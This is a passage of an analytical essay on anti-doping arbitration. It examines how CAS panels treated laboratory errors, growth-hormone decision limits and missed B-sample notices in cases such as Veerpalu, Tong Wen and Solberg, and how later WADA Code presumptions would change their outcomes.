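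They focus much more on the laboratory's records. An isotope instrument takes vials from numbered slots in an automatic sampler, and a sequence list records which vial it injects at each point. This list links each carbon value to one person's urine. According to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, an analyst interrupted the automatic run, exchanged portions in a slot by hand, and rebuilt the list by cutting and pasting to hide the change.

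The athletes found the problem by comparing the sequence file with the reports on individual samples, which did not match it. The panel's independent expert, Anthony Butch of the accredited laboratory in Los Angeles, listed as his first issue what the testing laboratory had injected and why. During the hearing, the testing laboratory agreed to supply its documents on one repeated injection but did not send them.

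That was the last of many disputes over access. The athletes had begun asking for information in February 2009, and the panel twice refused to order it before they had filed their full appeal. That summer the panel asked the laboratory for answers, and the athletes complained that many were too vague to mean anything. In December, the laboratory refused to hand over the relevant operating procedures, citing confidentiality and competition from other laboratories. It offered to show them to the arbitrators but not to the athletes, and the panel rejected the offer as a violation of basic procedure. The laboratory eventually supplied one of the two sections requested.

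The IOC said it had no authority over the laboratory, which the Beijing organising committee had set up and staffed, and suggested that the athletes ask the Swiss courts for help. It also produced a letter from WADA's science director, Olivier Rabin, stating that the laboratory was accredited and had correctly analysed six blind samples by the isotope method since 2006. Six samples are few enough that a laboratory with a 10% error rate would still get them all right about 53% of the time. The letter also could not explain what somebody had done to the sequence list in August 2008.

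The IOC mainly argued that both samples and both methods had given positive results. A positive B sample is good evidence against an accidental exchange of vials during the A analysis. But the IOC needed a confirmed isotope finding, and the list that connected the A results to the athletes was no longer trustworthy. According to the headnotes, a laboratory with sole control of critical evidence also cannot disadvantage athletes by withholding it. This ruling concerned validation studies, which the laboratory had done to check that its method worked.

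CAS had been much more lenient in the Landis appeal. In 2008, it allowed the Paris laboratory to overwrite earlier runs, interpreted the custody rules by their general "concepts" and trusted the final file. In 2010, it treated an unrecorded exchange of vials as a breach of a fundamental safeguard, although the technical document again said only that the laboratory "should" record all movement. The facts explain some of the difference. The Paris analysts had given innocent reasons for repeating their runs, and the panel believed them, while the Beijing list had been reconstructed in a way that concealed the change. But the 2010 panel also took a stricter view of what laboratories owe athletes in return for strict liability.

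Fox Sports' *CAS reinstates Olympic medals for hammer throwers* reported that CAS held the tests invalid because the laboratory had not respected international standards, and that CAS said the medals should be returned to the throwers. The invalid tests do not establish that the men were clean. When the panel considered the variation in the isotope results, it said it was comfortably satisfied that the B results confirmed an outside source of testosterone, more qualitatively than in exact quantity. It then expressed serious doubts about Devyatovskiy's result, but it had not accepted either man's claim that his testosterone was natural.

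### What happened to the rule

WADA abolished the different-analyst rule while the hammer throwers' appeals were pending. Version 6.0 of the ISL took effect on 1 January 2009 and required only that the same laboratory confirm both samples. The headnotes of the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *E. & A. v. IBU*, a biathlon case, confirm that the 2009 ISL removed the rule.

Laboratory directors had been complaining about the rule since before Landaluze won, and by the end of 2008 charges against at least three athletes, including Oliva, had failed because of it. Either would be an understandable reason to drop it. The change saved laboratories money and spared them awkward staffing arrangements, but when the same person prepares both samples, they can make the same mistake twice, so the B result is weaker evidence that the A result was right.

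The hammer throwers' hearing began in January 2010, a year after WADA deleted the rule. Under the 2027 ISL's provision on deleted requirements, their complaint about the analysts would have failed for that reason alone. Landaluze and Jenkins had their hearings while the rule was still in force.

### The same cases under the later causal test

If a panel applied the 2021 or 2027 edition of the Code to the three cases, with the same evidence and the laboratory rules of the time, each athlete would also have to show that the departure "could reasonably have caused" the finding.

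Jenkins would probably lose under the later test. Black suggested that an analyst might confuse a sample with a control or put vials in the wrong slots, which is possible in any laboratory. Jenkins would have to link such a mistake to positive results from two laboratories using different methods, and the Cologne results would count against her before USADA had to prove anything. Her panel could avoid this question because the breach alone shifted the burden of proof to USADA, and the two laboratories' failings then prevented USADA from meeting it.

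Landaluze's case is closer, but he would probably lose too. The analyst he complained about had done only the last steps on the A sample, so he would need to explain how a mistake there and another in the B analysis months later could have produced two positives. The fact that the UCI offered no evidence would help him only if he first made that explanation reasonably plausible. Still, the original panel found that nobody had shown the breach to be harmless. The rule was meant partly to prevent an undetected mistake from being repeated, so a generous panel might accept such a repetition as a reasonable possibility.

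That possibility exposes a weakness in the later test. A rule requiring a second person to catch unknown mistakes is hard to enforce if the athlete must first identify the mistake that person would have caught. An athlete who can prove only that the laboratory broke the rule may have no remedy, even though the missing check is why nobody can identify the mistake.

The hammer throwers would have the best chance of winning again. An unrecorded exchange of vials could assign one person's carbon values to another, so the altered list is directly linked to a possible false positive. That should be enough to shift the burden of proof to the IOC, which would have difficulty meeting it without the laboratory's missing documents. Devyatovskiy would probably still win because his isotope result was borderline even apart from the list. Tsikhan's outcome is less certain because his B sample was strongly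 positive on a different instrument, and a panel might accept that as proof that an exchange had not caused his result.

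## Veerpalu: challenging the method instead of the laboratory

Landaluze, Jenkins and the hammer throwers won by showing that a laboratory had broken a rule. Andrus Veerpalu, an Estonian cross-country skier with two Olympic gold medals, argued instead that the decision limits the laboratory had applied were unreliable. He won in 2013, even though the arbitrators found no fault with the laboratory.

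A laboratory can follow the ISL and still report a positive test for a clean athlete. Suppose, with invented figures, that WADA sets a decision limit of 100 for a natural hormone, and that one clean athlete in 50 has a level above it. A laboratory that correctly measures 103 in such an athlete must report a positive test. Because the fault is in WADA's limit, the athlete cannot point to a departure from the ISL, and the presumption in Article 3.2.2 stands.

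The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2011/A/2566 Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation* (2013) distinguishes the laboratory's work from the method it used. The federation (FIS) argued that the laboratory's accreditation created a presumption in favour of both its work and the test. The CAS panel presumed only that the laboratory had done the test properly, and required FIS to prove to the panel's comfortable satisfaction that the method and its decision limits were scientifically sound. The FIS doping panel, which had banned Veerpalu for three years, had said it was in no position to review a method approved by WADA.

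### How the test works

The pituitary gland releases growth hormone in about ten pulses a day, and its concentration in the blood can vary 500-fold between pulses and quiet periods, so a high concentration doesn't prove doping. A laboratory also can't distinguish manufactured growth hormone from the main natural form by its chemical structure, because the two are identical, according to *Growth hormone*, a review of the hormone's forms and how laboratories measure them.

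The body makes several forms of growth hormone, and the manufactured product contains only one. An injection raises the share of that form and suppresses the body's production of the others. The test measures the ratio between the main form and the rest, which stays fairly stable even when the total naturally rises and falls. The test can detect an injection only for the first 12 to 36 hours.

Laboratories use two kits with different antibodies, and each kit has its own decision limit. To prove an offence, the ratio must exceed the limit on both kits, in both the A and the B sample. A WADA official took Veerpalu's blood on 29 January 2011, and the accredited laboratory in Cologne reported these ratios:

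| Kit | Decision limit | A sample | B sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kit 1 | 1.81 | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Kit 2 | 1.68 | 3.07 | 2.00 |

Three of the four results were at least 45% above the limit. The fourth, from the B sample on kit 2, was only 19% above it, and Veerpalu needed to cast doubt on only one result.

He also argued that a fall in the ratio from 3.07 to 2.00 on the same kit showed that something was wrong with the test. The panel thought the low concentrations partly explained the fall. The main form had gone from 0.43 to 0.36 nanograms per millilitre and the others from 0.14 to 0.18, and when concentrations are this low, small changes in them can change the ratio a lot. The laboratory had also analysed the B sample 57 days after the A sample.

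### What the panel accepted

Veerpalu lost every argument about the handling of his blood. The sample took 42.5 hours to reach Cologne, and the laboratory did not separate the serum until 65 hours after collection. The panel found that the time limits he cited were recommendations. Three experts for FIS also testified that delay would lower the ratio, which could hide doping but not create a false positive.

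His challenge to the science of the method failed too. He suggested that hard training, altitude or unusual genetics had raised his ratio. In one study of eight undoped athletes, exercise raised a similar ratio by at most 48%, from 0.54 to 0.80, still far below either limit. Veerpalu offered no genetic evidence.

WADA had refused to give Veerpalu's experts the test kits because it feared that dopers would use them to learn how to beat the test. The panel accepted the refusal, mainly because a peer-reviewed article had described how the test worked. The scientists who developed the test also produced the kits and testified for FIS. This troubled the panel less than it might have, because it thought they were unlikely to risk their reputations by hiding faults.

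### Estimating a 1-in-10,000 event from 48 people

WADA wanted no more than one clean athlete in 10,000 to exceed a limit. According to the University of Southampton, whose researchers worked on a different growth hormone test, the International Olympic Committee never officially ratified this rate, although WADA and CAS accept it in practice. Neither side in Veerpalu's case questioned the rate.

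Observing such a rare result directly would take tens of thousands of clean athletes. WADA had far fewer, so it fitted a mathematical curve to the ratios it had and extended the curve to the point that only 0.01% of clean athletes should exceed. It did this once to set the limits and twice more to check them, using these samples from men:

| Study | Kit 1 | Kit 2 | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, used to set the limits | 109 Caucasian, 45 African | 117 Caucasian, 48 African | Lognormal |
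| 2009–2010, combined with the first study | 801 | 142 | Gamma |
| 2010–2011 | 1,297 | 352 | Gamma |

In the first study, WADA found it could not combine the two ethnic groups, because the African athletes tended to have higher ratios. It calculated a limit for each group and applied the higher one to everybody. The published limits therefore came from 45 men for kit 1 and 48 for kit 2.

A lognormal curve assumes that the logarithms of the ratios follow a bell curve. The logarithm of the limit is then 3.72 standard deviations above the average logarithm. If the typical clean ratio on kit 2 were 0.65 (an invented figure), a limit of 1.68 would require the logarithms to have a standard deviation of about 0.255. With only 48 men, both the average and the standard deviation are uncertain, and the calculation multiplies any error in the standard deviation by 3.72. The usual formula would give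 a 95% range for the true limit of about 1.37 to 2.06, which includes Veerpalu's weakest result, 2.00.

The limit also depends on the choice of curve. A gamma curve with the same average and spread has a thinner upper tail and would put the limit at about 1.52 instead of 1.68. Nobody can tell from 48 ratios which curve is right at the 99.99% point, because even the highest ratio gives little information about values beyond the top 2%.

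### Why the limits failed

The panel gave three reasons for not trusting the limits, the first of which was the small number of samples. WADA had at most 142 qualifying samples from men for kit 2 when it published the limits in June 2010, and still had no more than that when Veerpalu gave his blood. The 352 in the last study might have been enough in other circumstances, but the panel did not accept that they could justify limits first calculated from so few, given the change of curve.

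This reasoning is mostly right, but it's a little unfair to WADA. Veerpalu is white, and WADA applied a higher limit to him than the one calculated from the larger sample of 117 Caucasian men. That choice protected him, although 117 is still a small sample for estimating a 1-in-10,000 event.

The second reason was the change of curve, which FIS had handled badly. Osquel Barroso, a WADA scientist, had stated that WADA used a lognormal curve, and a statistician testifying for FIS had said the same of the larger set of samples. FIS did not disclose that WADA had used a gamma curve for both later studies until December 2012, six months after the hearing, when it answered the panel's second set of written questions. The panel thought a lognormal curve would have given significantly higher limits on the later data.

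Changing curves is not suspicious in itself. A small sample may fit several curves, and a larger one may rule some out. In the last study, the lognormal curve fitted so badly that a mismatch at least that large would arise less than 1% of the time if the curve were correct, and the panel accepted that WADA had reason to drop it. But a poor fit for one curve doesn't prove that the other is accurate in the extreme tail. The panel was entitled to ask for more evidence, especially from experts who had already given it a wrong account.

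The third reason was that WADA had left out some samples. It has to exclude samples from athletes who doped, or their high ratios will push the limit up and let other dopers through. But if it excludes samples because their ratios look suspiciously high, it may exclude clean athletes' samples and set the limit too low. In the last study, WADA excluded seven samples that were suspicious, came from confirmed users or had arrived in poor condition. The panel could not tell which samples WADA had excluded across the three studies or whether it had been right to exclude them.

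FIS had one piece of evidence that did not depend on a curve. Laboratories had run more than 10,000 of these tests and reported 12 positives. Four of those athletes had admitted using growth hormone, one had a medical exemption for it, and three had not contested the result. If the other eight results were correct, then even if the remaining four were all false, the test would have produced only about 4 false positives per 10,000 tests, so the limits could not have been far too low. Veerpalu replied that athletes may confess to get a shorter ban.

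The panel should have weighed this evidence when it ruled on the limits, but it did not. Still, the figures are less reassuring than they look, because so few athletes test positive for growth hormone that four false positives would mean a third of those accused were innocent.

The panel also did not consider how much the second kit protects clean athletes. A clean athlete would need an unusual ratio on both kits to test positive, which is less likely than an unusual ratio on one. How much less likely depends on whether the kits tend to err on the same samples. They measure the same blood and, according to *Detection of the GH Analogue Redalsomatropin Alfa in Sports Drug Testing*, use the same detection antibody, so their errors may not be independent.

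On 25 March 2013 the panel lifted the ban and ordered FIS to pay Veerpalu 10,000 Swiss francs towards his costs. It wrote that many factors suggested he had used growth hormone, and that new studies might confirm the limits or lead to higher or lower ones. Chance's *Statisticians Introduce Science to International Doping Agency* attributed the acquittal to WADA's "faulty use of statistics", but the panel decided only that FIS had not proved the limits sound.

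### The same limits in later cases

Athletes could still be prosecuted under the same limits after the ruling, although FasterSkier had reported that it made this effectively impossible. About a year later, the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) decided the case of Patrick Sinkewitz, a German cyclist. He had given a blood sample a few weeks after Veerpalu, and a German tribunal had cleared him. *CAS 2012/A/2857 NADA vs Patrick Sinkewitz* records A-sample ratios of 2.45 on kit 1 and 2.43 on kit 2, which were 35% and 45% above the limits. CAS held that his was not a borderline case in which an athlete should benefit from uncertainty about the limits. It banned him for eight years because it was his second offence.

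The Sinkewitz panel more usefully asked how far the athlete's result was above the limit, since uncertainty about the limit matters much less when the result is far above it than when it is close. On the invented figures above, Sinkewitz's 2.43 is well above the range in which the true limit for kit 2 might lie, while Veerpalu's 2.00 is inside it. But the A samples alone would not have distinguished the two cases in this way, since both of Veerpalu's ratios were higher than Sinkewitz's.

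In the third case, Juha Lallukka, a Finnish cross-country skier, tested positive in September 2011. FINADA (2013), the Finnish anti-doping agency, reported that a Finnish board had acquitted him in June 2013 because of shortcomings in how WADA had set the limits, and that a second board had upheld the acquittal that December in a divided vote. WADA appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which overturned the acquittal and banned him for two years in *CAS 2014/A/3488 WADA v. Juha Lallukka* (2014), issued on 20 November 2014. AP's *WADA says HGH test validated by skier's ban* (2014) quoted WADA's view that the decision "fully answers all the issues" from Veerpalu. WADA had an interest in saying so, but it had won a case in which its statistics were the main obstacle.

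Meanwhile, WADA had suspended routine growth hormone testing for more than a year. Owen, in *Human growth hormone testing poised to resume*, reported in August 2014 that WADA had published revised limits and cleared anti-doping bodies to start again. By then, scientists at an anti-doping laboratory had analysed more than 3,000 samples from routine testing and found that they supported the 2010 limits, so those limits may have been about right. The Veerpalu panel's decision could still be correct, because the panel had to decide whether FIS had proved the limits right in the case before it.

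The University of Southampton says that, because of CAS decisions, developers must now evaluate every anti-doping test against a large control group of elite athletes. Its own test measures two substances that rise after a growth hormone injection, and its limit allows for sample size. *Statistical methodology for age-adjustment of the GH-2000 score detecting growth hormone misuse* gives the figures for one version, based on 947 athletes. The average score is 6.54 and the standard deviation 1.24, so about 1 in 10,000 such athletes would be expected to score above 11.16. The formula adds 0.19 to allow for the finite sample, which brings the limit to 11.34 after rounding. This allowance shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 48 athletes with the same average and spread would require about 0.83.

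### What Article 3.2.1 now presumes

Veerpalu would face a different rule today. Under Article 3.2.1 of the WADA Code, a panel presumes that an analytical method or decision limit is scientifically valid if either WADA approved it "after consultation within the relevant scientific community" or it has been peer-reviewed.

An athlete who wants to rebut the presumption, or to argue that WADA never met the conditions for it, must first notify WADA of the challenge and its grounds. The panel may also notify WADA on its own initiative. Within ten days of receiving the notice and the case file, WADA may join the case as a party, make submissions without becoming one, or provide evidence in some other way. At CAS, the panel must appoint a scientific expert if WADA asks for one. The article gives athletes no matching right, though a panel can appoint an expert without being asked, as the first Landis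 panel did.

The athlete has to rebut the presumption on a balance of probability. Article 3.1 sets that standard for presumptions, with exceptions for Articles 3.2.2 and 3.2.3 but not for 3.2.1.

The presumption about methods entered the Code after Veerpalu's case. The FIS rules that applied to him, which followed the 2009 Code, had no such presumption, and their Article 3.2.1 was the laboratory presumption. By the 2021 edition of the Code, the laboratory presumption had become Article 3.2.2. WADA amended the Code in 2015, 2018, 2019 and 2021, but the 2018 and 2019 changes dealt with compliance and the reporting of certain natural substances. The presumption about methods therefore almost certainly dates from 2015, the first general revision after the award.

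The Veerpalu case probably prompted this article of the Code. The article covers decision limits by name and reverses the burden of proof on the question on which FIS lost. It also lets WADA defend its own work, whereas in Veerpalu's case WADA was not a party and FIS had to explain calculations it had not made. But this is an inference from the dates and the wording, because the Code gives no reason for the article.

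### Settled science or a closed check

The case for the presumption is that arbitrators are poor judges of statistics and shouldn't have to reassess them for each athlete. Veerpalu, Sinkewitz and Lallukka gave blood within about eight months of one another, under the same published limits. CAS cleared Veerpalu and banned the other two, both of whom national bodies had cleared. Some of that inconsistency came from differences in the results and the evidence, but a ban shouldn't depend on whether the three lawyers hearing the case find a gamma curve convincing. WADA can also consult specialists and gather data from all its laboratories, which no panel can do.

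Critics answer that nobody else can check WADA. *Outside* reported that the American football players' union made this argument when it was under pressure to accept the growth hormone test. Veerpalu's case supports the critics. FIS's first account of the calculations was wrong, and the error emerged because the panel kept asking questions that FIS had to answer to meet its burden of proof. If the panel had presumed the limits valid, FIS could have left Veerpalu to answer the questions, and he did not have the data.

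Veerpalu would probably have lost under a rule that requires the athlete to show that the limits are more likely than not invalid, because the panel doubted that they were reliable but did not find them wrong. His best remaining argument would have been that WADA had not consulted the scientific community properly, but the article does not define consultation or require WADA to publish the samples, exclusions or calculations behind a limit.

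The presumption is also probably unnecessary, because WADA and the German agency won against Lallukka and Sinkewitz before the presumption existed. FIS's main problem in Veerpalu was that it could not explain WADA's work. The rules on notice, intervention and experts address that problem directly, and would be just as useful if the organisation still had to prove that the limits were sound.

A presumption would be easier to defend if it applied only to limits that outsiders could examine. The Veerpalu panel came close to that position. It accepted the method, partly because a peer-reviewed article had described it, but rejected the limits, partly because only FIS and WADA knew how WADA had calculated them. Under Article 3.2.1, consultation can substitute for peer review, so the presumption can protect a limit that nobody outside the consultation could check.

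## Tong Wen: when a breach voided a result without proof of its effect

Like Veerpalu, Tong Wen, a Chinese judoka and Olympic champion, won her case without proving that a laboratory had made a mistake. CAS lifted her two-year ban in February 2011, two years before his award. The accredited laboratory in Cologne had found clenbuterol, a banned drug that builds muscle, in both her samples. But the International Judo Federation (IJF) had not told her that it was having the B sample opened, so neither she nor a representative was there. The panel held that this breach defeated the charge, whether or not her absence had affected the result.

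Under the rule for laboratory errors, the organisation always has a chance to prove that a breach did no harm. The IJF did not have that chance, because the panel followed two earlier cases in which CAS had treated the right to attend as so basic that a breach of it voided the result, whether or not the breach had affected that result.

### The gymnast and the skier

The principle comes from the case of Tchachina, a Russian rhythmic gymnast who gave a urine sample at the Goodwill Games in Brisbane in August 2001. An Australian laboratory found furosemide, a banned diuretic, and she asked for her B sample to be analysed. The rules of the International Gymnastics Federation (FIG) required FIG to write to her national federation with the date and time of that analysis. FIG did not do so, and the laboratory analysed the B sample without her, again with a positive result.

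In the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) case *CAS 2002/A/385 T. /International Gymnastics Federation (FIG)* (2003), FIG admitted the breach but called it minor and argued that it had not influenced the result. The panel started from earlier CAS decisions, which favoured FIG because they held that a breach voided a test only if it cast doubt on the test's reliability. On that basis the panel dismissed Tchachina's complaints that other people had signed the B report for the analysts and that the report bore the next day's date.

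The panel treated the missing letter differently. It wrote that, as a matter of principle, a procedural error can be serious enough to invalidate the whole test even if it is unlikely to have affected the result. FIG's rules gave gymnasts very few rights during testing, and the panel thought that ignoring one of them treated Tchachina "as the object of the doping test procedure not its subject".

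The panel still found that she had doped. It disregarded FIG's urine test result because of the breach, but she had admitted taking a food supplement called Hyper, and a Moscow laboratory had found about 19 milligrams of furosemide in each pill from her new supply. The panel called the proof overwhelming.

Kaisa Varis, a Finnish skier, appealed against the International Biathlon Union in 2008. She had asked for her B sample to be opened in front of her representative, and the union had not made reasonable efforts to arrange this. The panel disregarded the B result. It said CAS had to enforce an athlete's right to a reasonable opportunity to watch, even where all the other evidence pointed to doping. The decision widened the right, because giving notice would not be enough if the organisation made attendance impractical.

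### How the IJF came to open Tong's B sample

Tong gave her sample on 30 August 2009, after winning the world title in Rotterdam. The laboratory reported the A result to the IJF on 14 September. The IJF emailed the Chinese Judo Association two weeks later but did not contact Tong, who learned of the result on 18 October.

The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2010/A/2161 Wen Tong v. International Judo Federation* sets out Tong's account of what followed. Zhaonian Song, vice-president of the Chinese association and a member of the IJF's executive committee, told her that a B test would only antagonise the IJF and might bring a longer ban. She asked for the test anyway. On 10 November, the association withdrew her request without telling her. When the IJF wanted a statement from Tong herself, the association's interpreter dictated one and she signed it. The IJF replied that there was no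 evidence the association had misled her, and the panel did not decide the point.

The IJF then had the B sample tested anyway, on 25 November, without telling her. It never explained why.

The IJF lost the case because it had the B sample analysed. After that analysis, the judo rules, like the Code, required the B result to confirm the A result. The panel disregarded the B result because the IJF had given Tong no chance to attend the analysis. If the IJF had left the B sample sealed, the A result would have been enough, provided that her waiver was valid.

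The wording supports the panel's ruling, though it can look inconsistent to count the B analysis when ruling out reliance on the A sample alone and then disregard it as confirmation. Reliance on the A sample alone requires that the B sample "is not analyzed". The ruling also makes practical sense, because an organisation that could fall back on the A sample after a secret B analysis could look at the B result before deciding whether to tell the athlete about it.

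### What the IJF argued

The IJF argued that Tong had given up her right to the B sample analysis, that she could not accept the A result and later attack the B result, and that a full rehearing at CAS made up for any earlier unfairness. The award does not record any argument by the IJF that her absence had made no difference to the B result.

The panel answered that the athlete's right to attend applies no matter who requests the analysis. It also saw no sign that the IJF had relied on Tong's acceptance of the A result, since the IJF had gone on to have the B sample tested. Arbitrators can give an athlete the hearing that a federation denied her, but a rehearing cannot undo her absence when the laboratory opened the B sample.

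The IJF came closest to an argument about causation when it offered, in October 2010, to have the B sample tested again. Tong refused, and the IJF asked the panel to hold the refusal against her. The panel sensibly declined, because the laboratory had broken the seal long before. Someone watching a second test could see whether the analysts worked properly, but not what had happened to the urine since the sample was first opened.

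The B result also mattered to another dispute that the panel left open. Tong said that the instrument used for her A sample had not been calibrated for more than 18 months. The IJF replied that the instrument had detected its reference standard, and that it was properly calibrated by the time of the B test, which produced the same result. Without the B result, the IJF could have relied only on the reference standard.

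*Tong* is weaker authority than its confident wording suggests. The IJF refused to attend the hearing and filed no second submission, so nobody argued the opposing view there. Tong's lawyers had cited both the ISL and the judo rules. By then the causal test applied to breaches of the ISL, and the neighbouring article on other breaches contained the same words. But the panel relied on the judo rules and the earlier cases, and did not mention the causal test. Of those cases, *Tchachina* predates the Code, and Varis brought her appeal before the Code's 2009 edition took effect.

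### Article 3.2.3 and the new comment

Article 3.2.3 of the Code now covers breaches outside the laboratory. In general, a departure from any other international standard or anti-doping rule neither invalidates a result nor gives the athlete a defence. The article makes four exceptions, in which the burden can shift as it does for laboratory errors.

| What the organisation got wrong | What the breach could reasonably have caused |
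|---|---|
| Collecting or handling the sample | A violation based on an adverse analytical finding |
| Testing or case management for the athlete's biological passport, a record of blood or urine values over time | A violation based on the passport |
| Giving notice of the B sample opening | A violation based on an adverse analytical finding |
| Notifying the athlete of a whereabouts failure, or trying to locate the athlete | A violation based on whereabouts failures (missed tests or missing location details) |

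It is hard to see how a missing notice could cause a positive test, since the athlete's absence does not put clenbuterol into urine. The provision makes sense only if the athlete may rely on some error that an observer might have noticed, such as a damaged seal or the wrong bottle. WADA's comment on the notice exception supports this reading, because it says that an organisation would meet its burden by showing, for example, that an independent witness observed the opening and analysis and saw no irregularities. But the article does not settle whether the athlete must first offer evidence of a particular irregularity, which an athlete who was not there will rarely have.

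The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) had moved towards this position before the present text. According to the headnotes to *CAS 2016/A/4839 Anna Chicherova v. IOC* (2017), a Russian high jumper's appeal, the International Olympic Committee could open a B sample before an independent witness if it had made reasonable but unsuccessful attempts to accommodate the athlete. This fits *Varis*, which also depended on reasonable efforts. Chicherova also questioned the witnesses' independence, but the panel saw no evidence that any lack of it could reasonably have caused the finding. The *Varis* and *Tong* panels did not use this causal test.

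The 2027 comment is aimed at what remained of the older approach. It extends the causal test to "fundamental" breaches, whichever standard or rule the organisation broke. WADA presents this extension as a clarification of the article, introducing it with "For the avoidance of doubt".

The comment cites no decisions, but "fundamental" is the word the *Tong* panel used for the right to attend. Read literally, the comment overturns the reasoning of *Tong* and *Varis*, and the principle both took from *Tchachina*. Under it, Tong would probably lose on the same facts. Her B result would count unless she showed that something an observer might have caught could have produced it, and nothing in the award suggests what that might have been. If she did shift the burden, though, the IJF could struggle to meet it, because the award mentions no independent witness.

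The comment is not yet in force, so no panel has had to apply it. The World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide* contains little about the comment's purpose. Its list of significant changes to the Code, which WADA says is not exhaustive, skips from Article 2 to Article 4.4 and omits the comment. WADA also consulted more than 600 athletes and athlete commissions on the revision, but its summary of their answers covers six other topics in the Code, including shorter bans and the publication of cases. WADA may have thought that it was restating existing law, but it should have explained a change that removes a defence athletes had used successfully.

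### What the right to attend is for

The new comment and FIG's argument in *Tchachina* are both based on the view that procedural rights exist to make results accurate. On that view, a breach that could not have produced a false positive takes nothing from the athlete that should affect the verdict. Tong kept her world title although both samples were positive, and the panel said that its decision was not an exoneration. If she had doped, the IJF's mistake harmed the judokas she beat in Rotterdam, who had broken no rule.

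The facts of her case give this view some support. Tong blamed clenbuterol in meat. The IJF called that risk almost non-existent, though the World Anti-Doping Agency now describes the risk of contaminated meat in Mexico and China as well known. Contaminated meat would put real clenbuterol in her urine, and someone watching the B analysis in Cologne could not have traced it to meat eaten in China. Prompt notice of the A result might have helped her more, because she could have started looking for the source several weeks earlier. The IJF denied that this would have mattered, and the panel did not rule on it.

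The opposing view is that these rights are also meant to make the accuser follow the rules. The *Tong* panel quoted an earlier decision that, where athletes are strictly liable, it is of fundamental importance that "the rules have been clearly followed". It ended by saying that the IJF had failed to prove "diligent adherence" to them. This is a strange description of the burden of proof, since under the Code an organisation must prove doping, not its own good conduct, but it shows what the panel cared about. The IJF controlled the sample, the timetable and the documents, and had only to send one letter. If an organisation can fail to send that letter and still rely on the result, athletes have the right only when the organisation chooses to respect it.

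Tchachina's panel also had a reason unrelated to deterrence, which was that an athlete should take part in the process used to judge her, even if her presence changes nothing. Proof that the B result was correct will not satisfy people who accept this principle. But the principle does not explain why the remedy should be to throw out the result rather than to compensate the athlete or penalise the federation.

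The disagreement is partly about whether to judge accuracy in one case or across many. Suppose, with invented figures, that an observer would catch a serious fault in one B analysis out of 200. An athlete whom the organisation kept away from the analysis can show only a 0.5% chance of such a fault in her case, and a panel may well think that too small to be a reasonable possibility. Yet if organisations keep 1,000 athletes away, about five serious faults will go unnoticed, and all 1,000 complaints could fail under a test of causation applied to each athlete separately. Someone who cares only about accurate results therefore has a reason to want some penalty for failing to give notice, much like the reason behind the abolished different-analyst rule.

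An athlete can still be convicted after a breach voids a test result. In *Tchachina*, the panel threw out the test but convicted on the evidence of the pills. The Code makes this harder when the charge is that a substance was present, because the B sample, if analysed, must confirm the A sample. But the Code also has a separate offence of using a prohibited substance, which an organisation can prove by other reliable evidence, including admissions. The IJF relied on presence alone. Its other evidence was weak in any case, since Tong's letter accepted responsibility for the positive test but said that the only possible source was barbecued meat.

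An independent witness protects accuracy with fewer drawbacks than voiding results, though perhaps less well than the athlete's own expert, who has more reason to look for faults. WADA's comment does not specify who chooses the witness. Unlike the panel in Chicherova's case, it also does not require the organisation to have tried to notify the athlete first. An organisation could therefore ignore the athlete, bring its own witness and keep the result. WADA could prevent this by letting an organisation rely on the witness only if it had made a reasonable attempt to notify the athlete. Athletes would keep a real right to attend, and an organisation that had tried and failed to reach one would not lose a sound result.

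## Solberg and Bol: accredited findings that did not hold

Accredited laboratories reported Pedro Solberg, a Brazilian beach volleyball player, and Peter Bol, an Australian 800-metre runner, for doping. In each case, the body that would have prosecuted the athlete went to a second laboratory, and dropped the case when that laboratory's work did not support the first result. Both men avoided a doping charge without having to rebut the presumption at a hearing.

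### Solberg: two positives and a contradiction

Solberg gave a urine sample out of competition in May 2011. The Rio de Janeiro laboratory, the only accredited one in Brazil, reported that the sample tested positive for testosterone, and the international volleyball federation (FIVB) provisionally suspended him. According to Degun (2011), *Rio drug testing lab under investigation following false positive test*, FIVB lifted the suspension after a month because the laboratory was late in analysing the B sample. FIVB had not yet rejected the result.

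The B sample was also positive. That was normally enough to prove the offence, and a first steroid offence usually brought a two-year ban. But FIVB's experts had doubts about the laboratory's paperwork. According to FIVB statements in WorldofVolley's *Canada* (2012), FIVB reviewed the complete documentation and followed their advice to get another analysis before punishing the player. The accredited laboratory in Cologne did that analysis and cleared him, and FIVB closed the case in October, about five months after he gave the sample.

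Degun wrote that Cologne had found "no traces of testosterone", which can't be literally right, because men's urine normally contains some. Cologne presumably found that Solberg's own body had produced the testosterone. In *Rio's doping control lab for 2014 World Cup and 2016 Olympics reinstated*, Rowbottom (2012) traced the false report to Rio's isotope testing.

The presumption covered both accredited laboratories, so it could not help FIVB choose between their conflicting results. FIVB asked WADA to find out why they differed. WADA barred the Rio laboratory from isotope testing from 18 January 2012, and RNZ reported that this followed an investigation of the Solberg test. The bar was meant to last up to six months but lasted nearly nine. When WADA lifted the bar in October, it said that "proper corrective actions had been implemented", according to Associated Press' *WADA reinstates doping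 lab in Olympic host Rio* (2012). The suspension notice that WorldofVolley reproduced does not explain what the laboratory had done wrong.

### What a panel would have done with Rio's results

If FIVB had prosecuted Solberg on the Rio laboratory's two results, the outcome would have depended on that unexplained fault. The B analysis had not helped him, because the same laboratory had to analyse both samples. The panel would have presumed that the laboratory had followed the ISL unless he could find a relevant departure from it.

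FIVB's experts saw something questionable in the documents, so an expert working for Solberg might have seen it too. If it was a failed control or a badly calibrated instrument, Solberg could probably have shifted the burden of proof to FIVB, which would have struggled to prove the fault harmless. But the laboratory might have followed every written step and still measured the wrong carbon value, for example because another compound in his urine overlapped with the steroid. Solberg would then probably have lost, because he would have had no departure from the rules to prove.

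Cologne's result would not have clearly satisfied Article 3.2.2 either. A contrary result from another laboratory is strong evidence that the first one was wrong, but the article requires a departure from the ISL. Solberg could have argued that Rio must have departed from it somewhere, or that FIVB could not prove doping to the panel's comfortable satisfaction when the two laboratories disagreed. Most panels would probably accept the second argument, but he could make it only because FIVB had ordered the retest.

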